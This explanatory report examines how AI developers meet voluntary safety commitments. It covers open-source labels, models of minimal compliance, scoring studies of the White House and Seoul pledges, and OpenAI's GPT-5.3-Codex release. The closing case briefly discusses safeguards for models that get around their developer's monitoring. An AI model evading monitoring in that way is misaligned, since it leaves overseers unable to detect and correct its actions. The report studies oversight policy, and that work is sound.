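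Selection effects make the definition's influence hard to judge. The five models that passed came out before the final definition, so it can't have affected what their developers released. OSI was using them to test its draft, and might well have changed a draft that excluded the best-known open models. Apart from Google, the five models' developers were research groups that already favoured openness. OSI keeps no list of compliant systems, so Maris could speak only about the ones he knew. The surveys are probably biased in the opposite direction, since Mozilla chose notable releases and the index's headlines focus on striking failures.

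### What the label is worth in the EU

The EU AI Act gives developers a legal reason to want the open-source label. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation, give usage information to those who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), only the copyright policy and the training data summary are required if a model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. The Act separately excludes open-source AI systems from its scope, but *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) notes that this exclusion doesn't cover high-risk systems.

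To qualify for the lighter duties, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and how to use it. *MusGO* notes that this list omits training data. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the EU's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical chance of replicating the model.

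The EU therefore requires less than OSI does. A company could publish the weights of a modest model under a standard open licence, keep its training code and data private, and still qualify if it published the required summary. The licence requirement does exclude some models. Neither the EU nor OSI recognises Llama 2 as open source, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

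A company that only wants the exemption can get it with less work than OSI's weaker option requires. The exemption also seems to offer the largest developers only a modest benefit, because their most capable models are likely to count as systemic risks and so not qualify. These developers may want the label more for their reputation than for the exemption, though this is a guess.

### Different names for stronger and weaker releases

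*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) takes another approach. It sorts 17 components of a release into three classes, each with its own name:

- **Class III, Open Model,** is the most basic release and does not require the training datasets.
- **Class II, Open Tooling,** adds the code for training, testing and running the model, along with the evaluation data.
- **Class I, Open Science,** adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and intermediate versions of the weights.

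DeepSeek released R1's weights and training methods but no training data, which puts the model in Class III of the framework. OSI's definition gives the same name, "Open Source AI," to OLMo, which has open datasets, and Soofi S, which has a missing archive. In the framework, readers can expect a Class I, or "Open Science," model to come with its datasets. A model that barely met OSI's definition would fit the framework awkwardly, because it would include the data-processing code required for Class I but not the datasets, and it would probably drop to Class II.

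OSI rejects graded labels like this. Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, described open source in 2025 as a gate that a system either passes or doesn't. A participant in the OSI forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* warned that recognising degrees of openness helps open-washers. The warning has some force, since even the framework's lowest class has "open" in its name. But another participant pointed out that Mistral can put an open licence on its weights while keeping the data and code private, which isn't very meaningful openness either.

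### Revisions since 2024

OSI has not replaced version 1.0. On 21 October 2026, it held the first of a series of meetings to examine the definition's impact and practical application. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) presents the series as a discussion of the definition's future.

G7 digital ministers approved stricter wording on 29 May 2026 in a shared vocabulary for open AI, to which OSI contributed. According to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a discussion on a European open-source forum, the vocabulary's open-source category lets developers withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and requires them to provide information about what is missing. The category thus states explicitly that withholding data is a fallback, an interpretation OSI gives in its published answers.

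Soofi S could probably still qualify, because its licence prevents the team from redistributing the newspaper archive. The G7 condition would block a company that chose not to publish data it was free to share, but a developer who preferred secrecy might be able to avoid this by buying data under a contract that forbids sharing.

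## Why would a company take the weaker path, and why might it do more?

A developer that buys data under a contract forbidding publication has probably decided that secrecy is worth more to it than openness. Companies weigh their options in a similar way, if only informally, whenever a document gives them two ways to comply.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose a company counts only its own costs and benefits. It takes the strong path if

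b + q × V > c

where:

- c is the extra cost of the strong path, including any delay
- b is what the company gains from the strong path even if nobody notices, for example by catching a fault before it causes an expensive failure
- q is the chance that outsiders notice the difference between the two paths
- V is what the company gains if they do notice, such as sales or goodwill

The numbers below are invented. In the first two rows, the strong path costs the company 8 more than the weak one, being noticed for taking it is worth 20, and there is no private benefit. A 20% chance of being noticed is worth 4, so the company takes the weak path. A 50% chance is worth 10, so it takes the strong one. The company breaks even at a 40% chance (8 ÷ 20).

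| Situation | b | q | V | c | b + q × V | Path taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few outsiders notice | 0 | 20% | 20 | 8 | 4 | Weak |
| Many outsiders notice | 0 | 50% | 20 | 8 | 10 | Strong |
| Both paths earn the same label | 0 | 5% | 20 | 8 | 1 | Weak |
| Many notice, but the release is urgent | 0 | 50% | 20 | 12 | 10 | Weak |
| Few notice, but the company benefits anyway | 5 | 20% | 20 | 8 | 9 | Strong |

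A shared label lowers q because most people look no further than the label. For example, someone who checks only whether a model counts as open-source AI can't reward OLMo's developers for releasing their data. They released it anyway, presumably because they valued openness for its own sake.

Urgency raises the cost c. If the model wasn't due to launch for another four weeks anyway, a four-week outside evaluation costs little more than the evaluator's fee. If a rival is about to release something similar, the evaluation may also cost the company four weeks of sales. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes this competition as a prisoner's dilemma. The companies would all be better off if they kept to strong safety practices, but each can gain an advantage by cutting corners while the others don't.

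The rule leaves out harm to everyone other than the company. Suppose the strong path would prevent 100 units of harm, 3 of which the company would have borne itself, and would cost 8 more than the weak path. Taking it would leave the world 92 better off. But with a 20% chance of notice, the company expects a return of only 7, made up of 3 from the harm it avoids and 4 from the chance of being noticed. That is less than the extra cost of 8, so it takes the weak path.

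The rule is also easy to abuse, because someone can put whatever explains a company's behaviour into b after the fact. It is more useful for working out how a change in wording or circumstances would shift the incentives than for predicting what a particular company will do.

### Pressures to do more

Customers are the most obvious source of pressure, but they mainly punish faults that affect them. A business will complain quickly if its AI agent deletes its files. It has much less reason to ask whether the developer tested the model's ability to help someone make biological weapons.

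Liability can discourage some weak choices that customers don't notice. Wildeford notes that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers take the strong path, a company that took the weak one may have to justify its choice after an accident, even though the commitment allowed it. But the same comparison could protect companies that take the weak path if most others do too, so liability probably reinforces common practice more than it improves it.

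Employees can also pressure a company into doing more. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a US military AI project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. But in 2021 it took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. It later dismissed employees who protested against that contract, and in early 2025 it formally dropped the promise.

Companies may do more because they expect a law. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines' voluntary safety practices later formed the basis of formal rules. A company that already follows a practice will find it easier to comply once the practice becomes compulsory, and it can hope that legislators copy its version. Expecting a law could also lead a company to do less, since it might avoid a burdensome practice if it feared that lawmakers would make it permanent.

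Finally, companies have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. An accident could ruin the developer, and its executives and their families would be exposed to the worst outcomes like anyone else. The benefit of avoiding a disaster belongs in b and doesn't depend on publicity. Its size depends on how likely the company thinks a disaster is, which is one of the most disputed questions in the industry.

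### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has popularised the idea that a developer can get its competitors to raise their safety standards by showing that safety and commercial success are compatible. Once one company publishes a safety framework, customers and journalists can ask the others why they haven't. In the rule's terms, the leader raises q for its rivals.

Competition probably explains some of the frameworks. Anthropic published the first, and Wildeford counted new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. But competition can't explain all of them, given the promises made in Seoul. Meta's framework also came 17 months after Anthropic's, which is a slow response to a competitor in this industry.

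Critics accept that competition can improve safety, but they object that it doesn't guarantee every developer will become safe enough. If a single careless company could cause a catastrophe, the slowest adopter matters more than the leader, and a company with few safety-minded customers or employees may feel hardly any pressure. Critics therefore want legal minimums alongside competition. Anthropic does not appear to have argued that competition would be enough by itself.

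### Choosing who does the judging

Sometimes the weaker path is to pick a lenient certifier. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyse that choice as a three-stage game. The owner of a product or idea first picks a certifier. The certifier then studies it and decides whether to endorse it, possibly after demanding changes. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it.

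Some certifiers sympathise more with a product's owner and others more with its users. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more users. An owner needs that extra persuasion if its product is only mildly attractive. If the product is very attractive, the owner can choose a friendlier certifier and make fewer concessions. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found a matching pattern among real standard-setting bodies, where better standards tended to go through those friendlier to their sponsors.

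If this carries over to AI, a leading developer might hire a lenient auditor because customers will buy its model whatever the auditor concludes. That choice would then be poor evidence that the model is bad. But the market would also put the least pressure on the developers with the most popular products, whose models may well be the ones that most need a strict audit.

The result depends on users knowing how tough each certifier is, and it concerns quality as users experience it. Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes things worse when the standard is more attractive. That conclusion is hard to apply to AI risks that fall mostly on people who never chose to use the model.

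A company may be able to try more than one auditor. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, observe that sellers usually apply to the most demanding certifiers first and work their way down after rejections, and that many certifiers keep rejections secret. They cite a finding by US financial regulators that a rating agency might accept a "break-up fee" and leave an unwelcome rating unpublished. Under the September 2026 accord, a company that doesn't have to name its auditor could replace it without the public finding out.

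### Labels whose strictness buyers don't know

In *Label Confusion*, Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) model environmental labels on consumer goods and make the opposite assumption about what buyers know. A firm knows both the quality of its product and the standard behind the label, while buyers know only the range of possibilities. The firm can't change the product's quality, certification has a fixed cost, and the label is pass or fail.

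In the simplest example, a product's quality and the standard's strictness can each be anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A buyer who has seen nothing expects 0.5 for both. A label proves that the quality is at least as high as the standard, either because the product is good or because the standard is easy. So the buyer raises the estimate of quality to 0.67 and lowers the estimate of strictness to 0.33. If buyers knew the standard, labelled products would average 0.75.

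Harbaugh and colleagues call the downward revision the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about refusing to join a club that would accept him. The effect is strongest for firms with bad reputations. When a distrusted company announces that it complies with a safety commitment, people may think less of the commitment instead of better of the company. A distrusted company that has improved therefore gets little reward for saying so.

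Adding labels makes the problem worse. Buyers can't tell which label is the strict one, so any label shows only that the product met the easiest standard. Under the same assumptions, the expected quality of a labelled product with n labels on the market is (n + 3) ÷ (2n + 4). It falls from 0.67 with one label to 0.63 with two and 0.58 with four, and continues towards 0.5, where a label carries no information. An either-or clause has the same effect more directly, because it gives both paths one name.

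Good firms may leave a voluntary scheme if they think its standards are too lax. *Choosing the Right Eco-Label for Your Product* (Delmas, Nairn-Birch and Balzarova, 2013) mentions the cleaning-products maker Ecover, which boycotted the EU's eco-label in 2009 because it thought lax standards let in weaker firms. Firms that can't meet a strict standard, by contrast, benefit when buyers stay confused.

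Which of the two models fits AI depends mostly on who is judging the standard. Harbaugh and colleagues say theirs suits consumer markets better than trade between businesses, where buyers have strong reasons to find out what a standard means. A bank signing a large contract can read a developer's safety framework, and specialists like those at SaferAI already compare frameworks line by line. Someone choosing a chatbot on a phone almost certainly won't read one. Heyes, Kapur and colleagues (2018) later modelled consumers who can make an effort to learn what labels mean, in *But What Does it Mean?*, and this is probably closer to the truth than either extreme.

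### Reasons to permit a weak path

Insisting on the strong path has drawbacks too, partly because nobody may know yet what that path should be. Wildeford argues that methods for guarding against AI risks are still at an early stage, and that trying a practice voluntarily shows whether it would work as law. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a warning, because its reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. A commitment that named one particular safety test in 2023 might have left companies running a test that was no longer very informative.

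Fixed costs also fall hardest on small firms. A hypothetical $500,000 outside evaluation would take 5% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.005% for one that earns $10 billion. This is a good reason to include an easier option in a commitment meant for the whole industry, but it does little to justify the easy options in the accord, whose signatories include some of the largest companies in the world.

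Sometimes a company can't take the strong path. A licence may forbid a developer to share its data, as with Soofi S, or no qualified evaluator may be available. Such obstacles justify a weak path for the companies that face them, but not for companies that could do better and would rather not.

### Wider participation or stricter terms

The remaining argument for a weak path is that more companies will sign. Scholars of international treaties have argued about this trade-off for decades. In the early 1990s, several pointed out that states usually comply with treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them, and concluded that technical help and transparency work better than punishment.

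Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the observation but not the conclusion. They compared treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes if it switches to easier pieces, so counting mistakes won't show whether rehearsals matter. States similarly choose which treaties to join, and they tend to avoid those they expect to break. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. For example, SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, left room for the number of weapons to grow by 50–70%.

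Deeper agreements are also more tempting to break. In Downs and colleagues' model of two states with 100% tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of much more than 37%. Compliance with an AI commitment likewise doesn't show that the commitment is deep. If all six signatories of the accord hire an auditor by 31 December, they will have complied perfectly with that deadline, but the commitment will have no depth for any company that was going to hire one anyway.

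The economist Scott Barrett has argued for broad treaties, with some reservations. Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, showed that countries can often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty that everyone joins than with a "narrow but deep" one. This result requires somewhat relaxing the usual assumption of rationality. Later, Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, praised the Paris Agreement for bringing in 195 states but asked whether they agreed only because it required so little. In his laboratory experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, groups set goals that were too weak, and individuals pledged less than those goals required and contributed less than they had pledged. Strict wording had not solved the problem in the earlier Kyoto Protocol either. It set binding limits but had no means of enforcing them, the United States stayed out, and Canada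 withdrew.

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) gives a formula for when breadth benefits an agreement's members. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each member gains 1 for every unit of effort by each other member, and loses half the square of its own effort. If six keen companies each make an effort of 5, each gets 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. Other companies will join only if the agreed effort drops to 2. If three join at that level, each member gets 16 − 2 = 14, so the six are better off with the shallower agreement.

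Outsiders may not benefit from the wider agreement. With three newcomers, total effort falls from 30 to 18, and it would take ten to push it above 30. If safety depends on the total, as it might with shared research, the narrow agreement is better for the public until then. But if one reckless developer is enough to cause the harm, raising three companies from 0 to 2 could be worth more than the effort the other six give up. Anyone arguing for wide participation therefore needs to specify the danger and show that an effort of 2 reduces it.

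Harstad finds that a broad agreement with looser terms does better than a narrower, stricter one when there are many potential members and few of them would join regardless. Those conditions fit climate policy better in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Frontier AI has far fewer important players, and some have already accepted legal duties, so his conditions seem to favour stricter terms there. They favour looser terms in areas such as image labelling, where many companies make generators. He also notes that the trade-off sometimes disappears, because members have less reason to cheat when a larger group would stop cooperating in response. Downs and colleagues admitted that they did not know whether states have to choose between strict terms and broad membership.

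A third design in Harstad's chapter requires more of the keen members than of the reluctant ones. In the example, six companies at 5 and three at 2 would produce a total of 36, more than either uniform agreement. A clause with a strong and a weak path could achieve that without anyone sorting the companies into groups. But such a clause doesn't require the keen companies to stay at 5, and if they all drop to 2, the total falls back to 18.

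## How often do companies do only the minimum?

A study could in principle measure how often companies do only the minimum. The researchers would pick clauses that offer at least two options and rank those options in advance for a stated purpose. For each company, they would check that the clause applied and that the options were open to it, then look for public evidence of which one it took. If W companies took only the weakest option and S companies did something stronger, the share doing only the minimum would be W ÷ (W + S). Companies that did neither would be in breach, and the researchers would count them separately.

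No published study appears to have measured how often AI companies do only the minimum their commitments allow. Several have measured related things, such as how many promised actions a company has documented or how much its safety framework promises. These studies provide useful but indirect evidence.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this question. The researchers split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 otherwise. The evidence runs to the end of 2024. Two people scored every item separately and agreed on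 363 of the 480 judgements, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion, and attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed a year after most of the others. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The gap was even larger between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and the other ten companies (74.4% against 40.7%).

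Both groups of 2023 signatories had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. That seems plausible, since several of the later signatories mostly sell services built around AI and have less to report about frontier models.

A score of 1 means that a company's documents met the scorers' standard, so 53% isn't the share of promises kept, and the remaining 47% isn't the share broken. Where the wording was vague, the scorers used what they considered the minimum viable standard. A company that just met it got the same score as one that did far more, so the scores can't show which companies did only the minimum.

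Scores also depended on how much detail a company reported. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but scored zero for both kinds because it gave too little detail about what they covered or how they worked. Cohere earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, as did three other companies. The commitment asks for outside experts in a testing regime for all major releases, so one event seems to fall short of the minimum.

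### The best and worst kept promises

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92.2%. But half of the 16 companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and the scorers gave them full marks by default. The other eight averaged about 84%, which was still the best result for any commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is therefore a little misleading when it says of one study's results that companies showed "the highest commitment" to such measures, since some of them had nothing to mark.

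Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, and the difference seems to come from how Palantir was scored. The scorers did not regard Palantir as a frontier developer. The average is 17% if the promise still applies to Palantir and it gets a zero, and 22.9% if the promise does not apply and it gets full marks by default.

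The next lowest scores were for rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34.4%), and for red-teaming and work on society's greatest challenges (both about 35%). Scores on individual indicators varied more. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to give the government unpublished information. No company had a lasting programme to help citizens understand the technology.

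### What a missing record can mean

A score of zero has at least four possible explanations. The company may have broken its promise, done the minimum and not thought it worth announcing, or done a great deal and kept quiet, or the promise may never have applied to it. The signatories had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, except in the commitment on public reporting.

A company's silence about a promise is stronger evidence of inaction when companies that keep the promise usually say so. Suppose half of all companies keep a promise and 95% of those say so publicly. A silent company then has about a 5% chance of having kept it. If only 30% of the companies that keep it say so, the chance is about 41%. Bug bounties are like the first case, because a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Protecting model weights is more like the second, since a detailed account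 of a company's defences might help a thief. The zeros for bounties are therefore much stronger evidence of inaction than the zeros for weight security.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) handled this problem more carefully in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They collected public information, up to the end of 2025, on 30 AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with little human involvement. They wrote "None found" where they found nothing, wrote "None" only where they could confirm that something did not exist, and used a third label for questions that didn't apply.

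Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests. They found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, and found such testing documented for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories.

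The team also sent the companies their entries and gave them four weeks to make corrections. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A gap that remains after a company has had a chance to fill it is slightly better evidence than one nobody asked about, although a busy company might ignore such an email whatever its practices.

Even so, these figures are weak evidence of how often companies do the minimum. The index covers agents rather than the models they run on, and most of the agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers do publish safety tests. Some of the companies, such as HubSpot and Zapier, signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so a missing test result from them can't be a breach of either.

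### How much the frameworks promise

Other studies grade the promises themselves, as Stelling and colleagues did for twelve safety frameworks. They partly account for weak options by giving a lower score to a measure that a company "may consider" than to one it says it will take. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

Internal checks were among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which staff check whether a process works as described, independently of the people who run it. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Companies also promised little about outside scrutiny. Only OpenAI and G42 described a process for third parties to verify safeguards against misuse, and both left its use to their own discretion. No company promised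 not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators.

A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. At least one competitor has therefore promised more on most of what a typical framework lacks, so the low scores don't prove that stronger promises are impractical. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is widest in governance because companies can borrow established methods from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still under development.

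Framework scores don't always match broader ratings of the same companies. In this study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which rates companies' wider safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their study's focus on explicit commitments, since Meta's framework has more of these in some areas and Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. They also disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, helped G42 write its framework, which came third. They published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check how they reached G42's.

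### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade companies on both their promises and their practice. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

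The index covers external testing under risk assessment, where three of the six indicators measure independent review of a company's safety evaluations, outside testing before release, and bug bounties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in this area, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and the other four companies failed. Each published grade combines all six indicators, so it doesn't show how a company did on external testing alone, though the institute attributes OpenAI's narrow lead partly to its varied use of external testers.

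Grades for safety frameworks ranged from a B- for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The reviewers complained that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions, and that several leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause. These criticisms partly agree with what Stelling and colleagues found, but they are not fully independent confirmation, because the institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI.

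The grades warrant caution. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies disclose and cannot verify their claims. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every area. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether an average of C came from general agreement or from a B and a D.

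The choice of indicators is also open to criticism. The ten indicators on information sharing include whether a company filled in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could lose marks for opposing such a ban even if it has kept every promise it made.

The larger problem here is that the grades don't depend on what a company promised. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a D- for safety frameworks, and neither has published one. But Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu AI, promised in Seoul to publish a framework, while Alibaba made no such promise. Similarly, Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F, though only Mistral had made the Seoul promise. Of these four companies, only Z.ai and Mistral broke their word, although the reviewers may well be right that the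 public is equally unprotected in each pair.

### Companies that never published a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is unusually easy to check because anyone can see whether a company has published one. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that eight of the twenty signatories (40%) had not kept it, which fits the count of twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

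Stelling and colleagues name six of the missing companies: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two other signatories, IBM and Samsung, are not among these six or the twelve whose frameworks they assessed, which would account for the difference between the counts. Zhang and colleagues note that none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, but most of the companies without one are based elsewhere.

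Some of the eight may have published frameworks since, particularly now that laws in California and the EU require them from certain developers. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Z.ai, one of the eight, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

These eight companies did less than the minimum. The promise required little, since a short document that set out thresholds and said that no outsiders took part in testing could have met much of it. It is a little surprising that so many companies didn't do even that. Companies evidently don't always comply even when it is easy, and someone who looked only for minimal compliance would miss these cases.

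### Choices that outsiders can see

Wang and colleagues did not directly measure how often companies do only the minimum, but the records they published with their scores allow a rough attempt. The best commitment to use is the promise to reward people who report flaws, which a company can meet by starting a new scheme or extending an existing one. The scorers treated these options as separate indicators, so a company that did only one got 50%, even though the "or" in the clause means it had complied in full.

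Four companies (Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta) had documented only the easier option, extending an existing programme. Inflection had set up a new bounty, but it had no existing programme to extend. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got credit for both options, though Anthropic's two credits rest on a single source, as do OpenAI's. The other eight companies had no qualifying record of either. Half of the signatories had therefore shown that they met the clause as written, which is better than the average score of 34.4% suggests.

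Of the eight companies that had shown compliance, four did only the minimum. Across all 16 companies, the share could range from 25% (4 out of 16), if the eight silent companies had all set up new bounties without documenting them properly, to 75% (12 out of 16), if they had all quietly extended existing programmes. Neither extreme is likely, because companies have good reason to advertise a bounty. Some of the silent companies were probably in breach, and others may have had no model that the promise covered.

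The table adds three other choices from the same commitments. A company counts as sortable if the public record shows which path it took.

| Choice | Weak path | Strong path | What the records show | Sortable companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Extend an existing programme | Set up a new bounty | 4 weak only, 4 strong, 8 neither | 8 of 16 |
| Safety forum | Join one that develops shared standards | Join one that also exchanges confidential information about risks | 9 weak, 7 strong | 16 of 16 |
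| Marks on AI-generated images | Use one kind of mark | Use both provenance data and a watermark | 7 had at least one mark, 1 had none | 0 of 8 |
| Results of tests for severe risks | Withhold what would be irresponsible to publish | Publish them | 5 published, 11 did not | 5 of 16 |

The row on marks is empty because one kind of mark was enough to earn the point, so nobody needed to look for a second. The records mention only provenance data for images from Adobe, Microsoft and Stability AI, and only watermarks for images from Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but any of these companies might have used both. In the last row, we can see only when a company took the strong path. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia published some safety results but none on chemical, biological or nuclear risks, and an outsider can't tell whether they withheld those results or never ran the tests.

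Companies can be sorted into those that took the weak path and those that took the strong one on only the first two choices, which account for four of the 30 indicators, or about 13%. Sorting them on the second choice requires a lenient reading, because it relies on which forums a company belongs to and not on what it tells the other members. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and the scorers credited seven of them with belonging to a forum that also exchanges confidential information about risks. Two of the other nine, IBM and Salesforce, got credit under a different indicator for sharing non-public safety information with other companies, because they belong to the AI Alliance. Counting that as the strong path would raise the number of companies on it from seven to nine.

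Four of eight companies took the weak path on one choice, and nine of 16 did on the other. Both figures come from one set of commitments and a few large American firms, which is too little evidence to conclude that companies do the minimum about half the time. Of the eight companies that can be sorted on both choices, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI took the strong path twice, only Adobe took the weak path twice, and the other four took each path once. Amazon, Google and Meta joined a forum that shares information about risks but only extended their bounty programmes, while Inflection took the strong path only on bounties.

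This is some evidence against the idea that companies divide neatly into those that do the minimum and those that do more. It is weaker evidence that the commitments changed anything, because six of the seven companies on the strong path for forums got there through the Frontier Model Forum. Four of those six founded it in July 2023, the same month they signed the commitments, and may well have been planning it before they signed.

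## What do individual cases show?

Scores and counts show what companies did but rarely why. In a few cases, the relevant clause, the company's conduct and its explanation are all public, so outsiders can judge whether the company exceeded, just met or fell short of the minimum the clause requires. People may still disagree about what that minimum is.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a condition in the wrong column

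On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software with little supervision. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, a rating for models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what follows from that rating. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. But the risk column describes models that get around OpenAI's own monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

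On a strict reading, OpenAI needs the safeguards before its staff widely use any model rated High for cybersecurity. On a lenient reading, it needs them only if the model is also capable of long-range autonomy, because otherwise the risk doesn't arise.

OpenAI followed the lenient reading and monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. In a note in the same document, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous", said it had always meant the lenient reading, and promised to make this more explicit in later versions. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model had long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes.

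The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that holds large developers to their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group argued OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. The group also said OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that its internal experts had confirmed the autonomy test results. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

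The wording seems to favour the strict reading. OpenAI attached conditions to individual safeguards where it wanted them, such as by requiring some protections against misuse only "for external deployment". Its framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make to argue that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, which suggests that OpenAI has to make that argument in a safeguards report and can't use it as a reason to skip the report. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted ten months before the dispute, also took the strict view, but qualified it with "probably".

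OpenAI's reading has some support in the text, however. The column's heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and under the framework staff first identify how a risk could arise, then choose safeguards to match. A safeguard might therefore depend on autonomy if the risk does.

Even on the lenient reading, the evidence about autonomy was mixed. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard security tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one set of tests by Irregular, an outside security firm.

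It is therefore disputed whether OpenAI met the minimum its commitment required. Under the strict reading it did not, and its note revised the commitment. Under the lenient reading OpenAI did only the minimum, provided the model lacked autonomy. The timing counts against the company, because it announced its interpretation on the day it released the model concerned.

In the same release, OpenAI probably did more than another clause of its framework required. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex met the definition of High. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, but the company considers this necessary but not sufficient for the rating, and its advisers could have asked for more research first. OpenAI instead rated the model High as a precaution and applied safeguards against misuse.

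### What happened under SB 53

No public finding or fine over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have been issued by early December 2026. In February, the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

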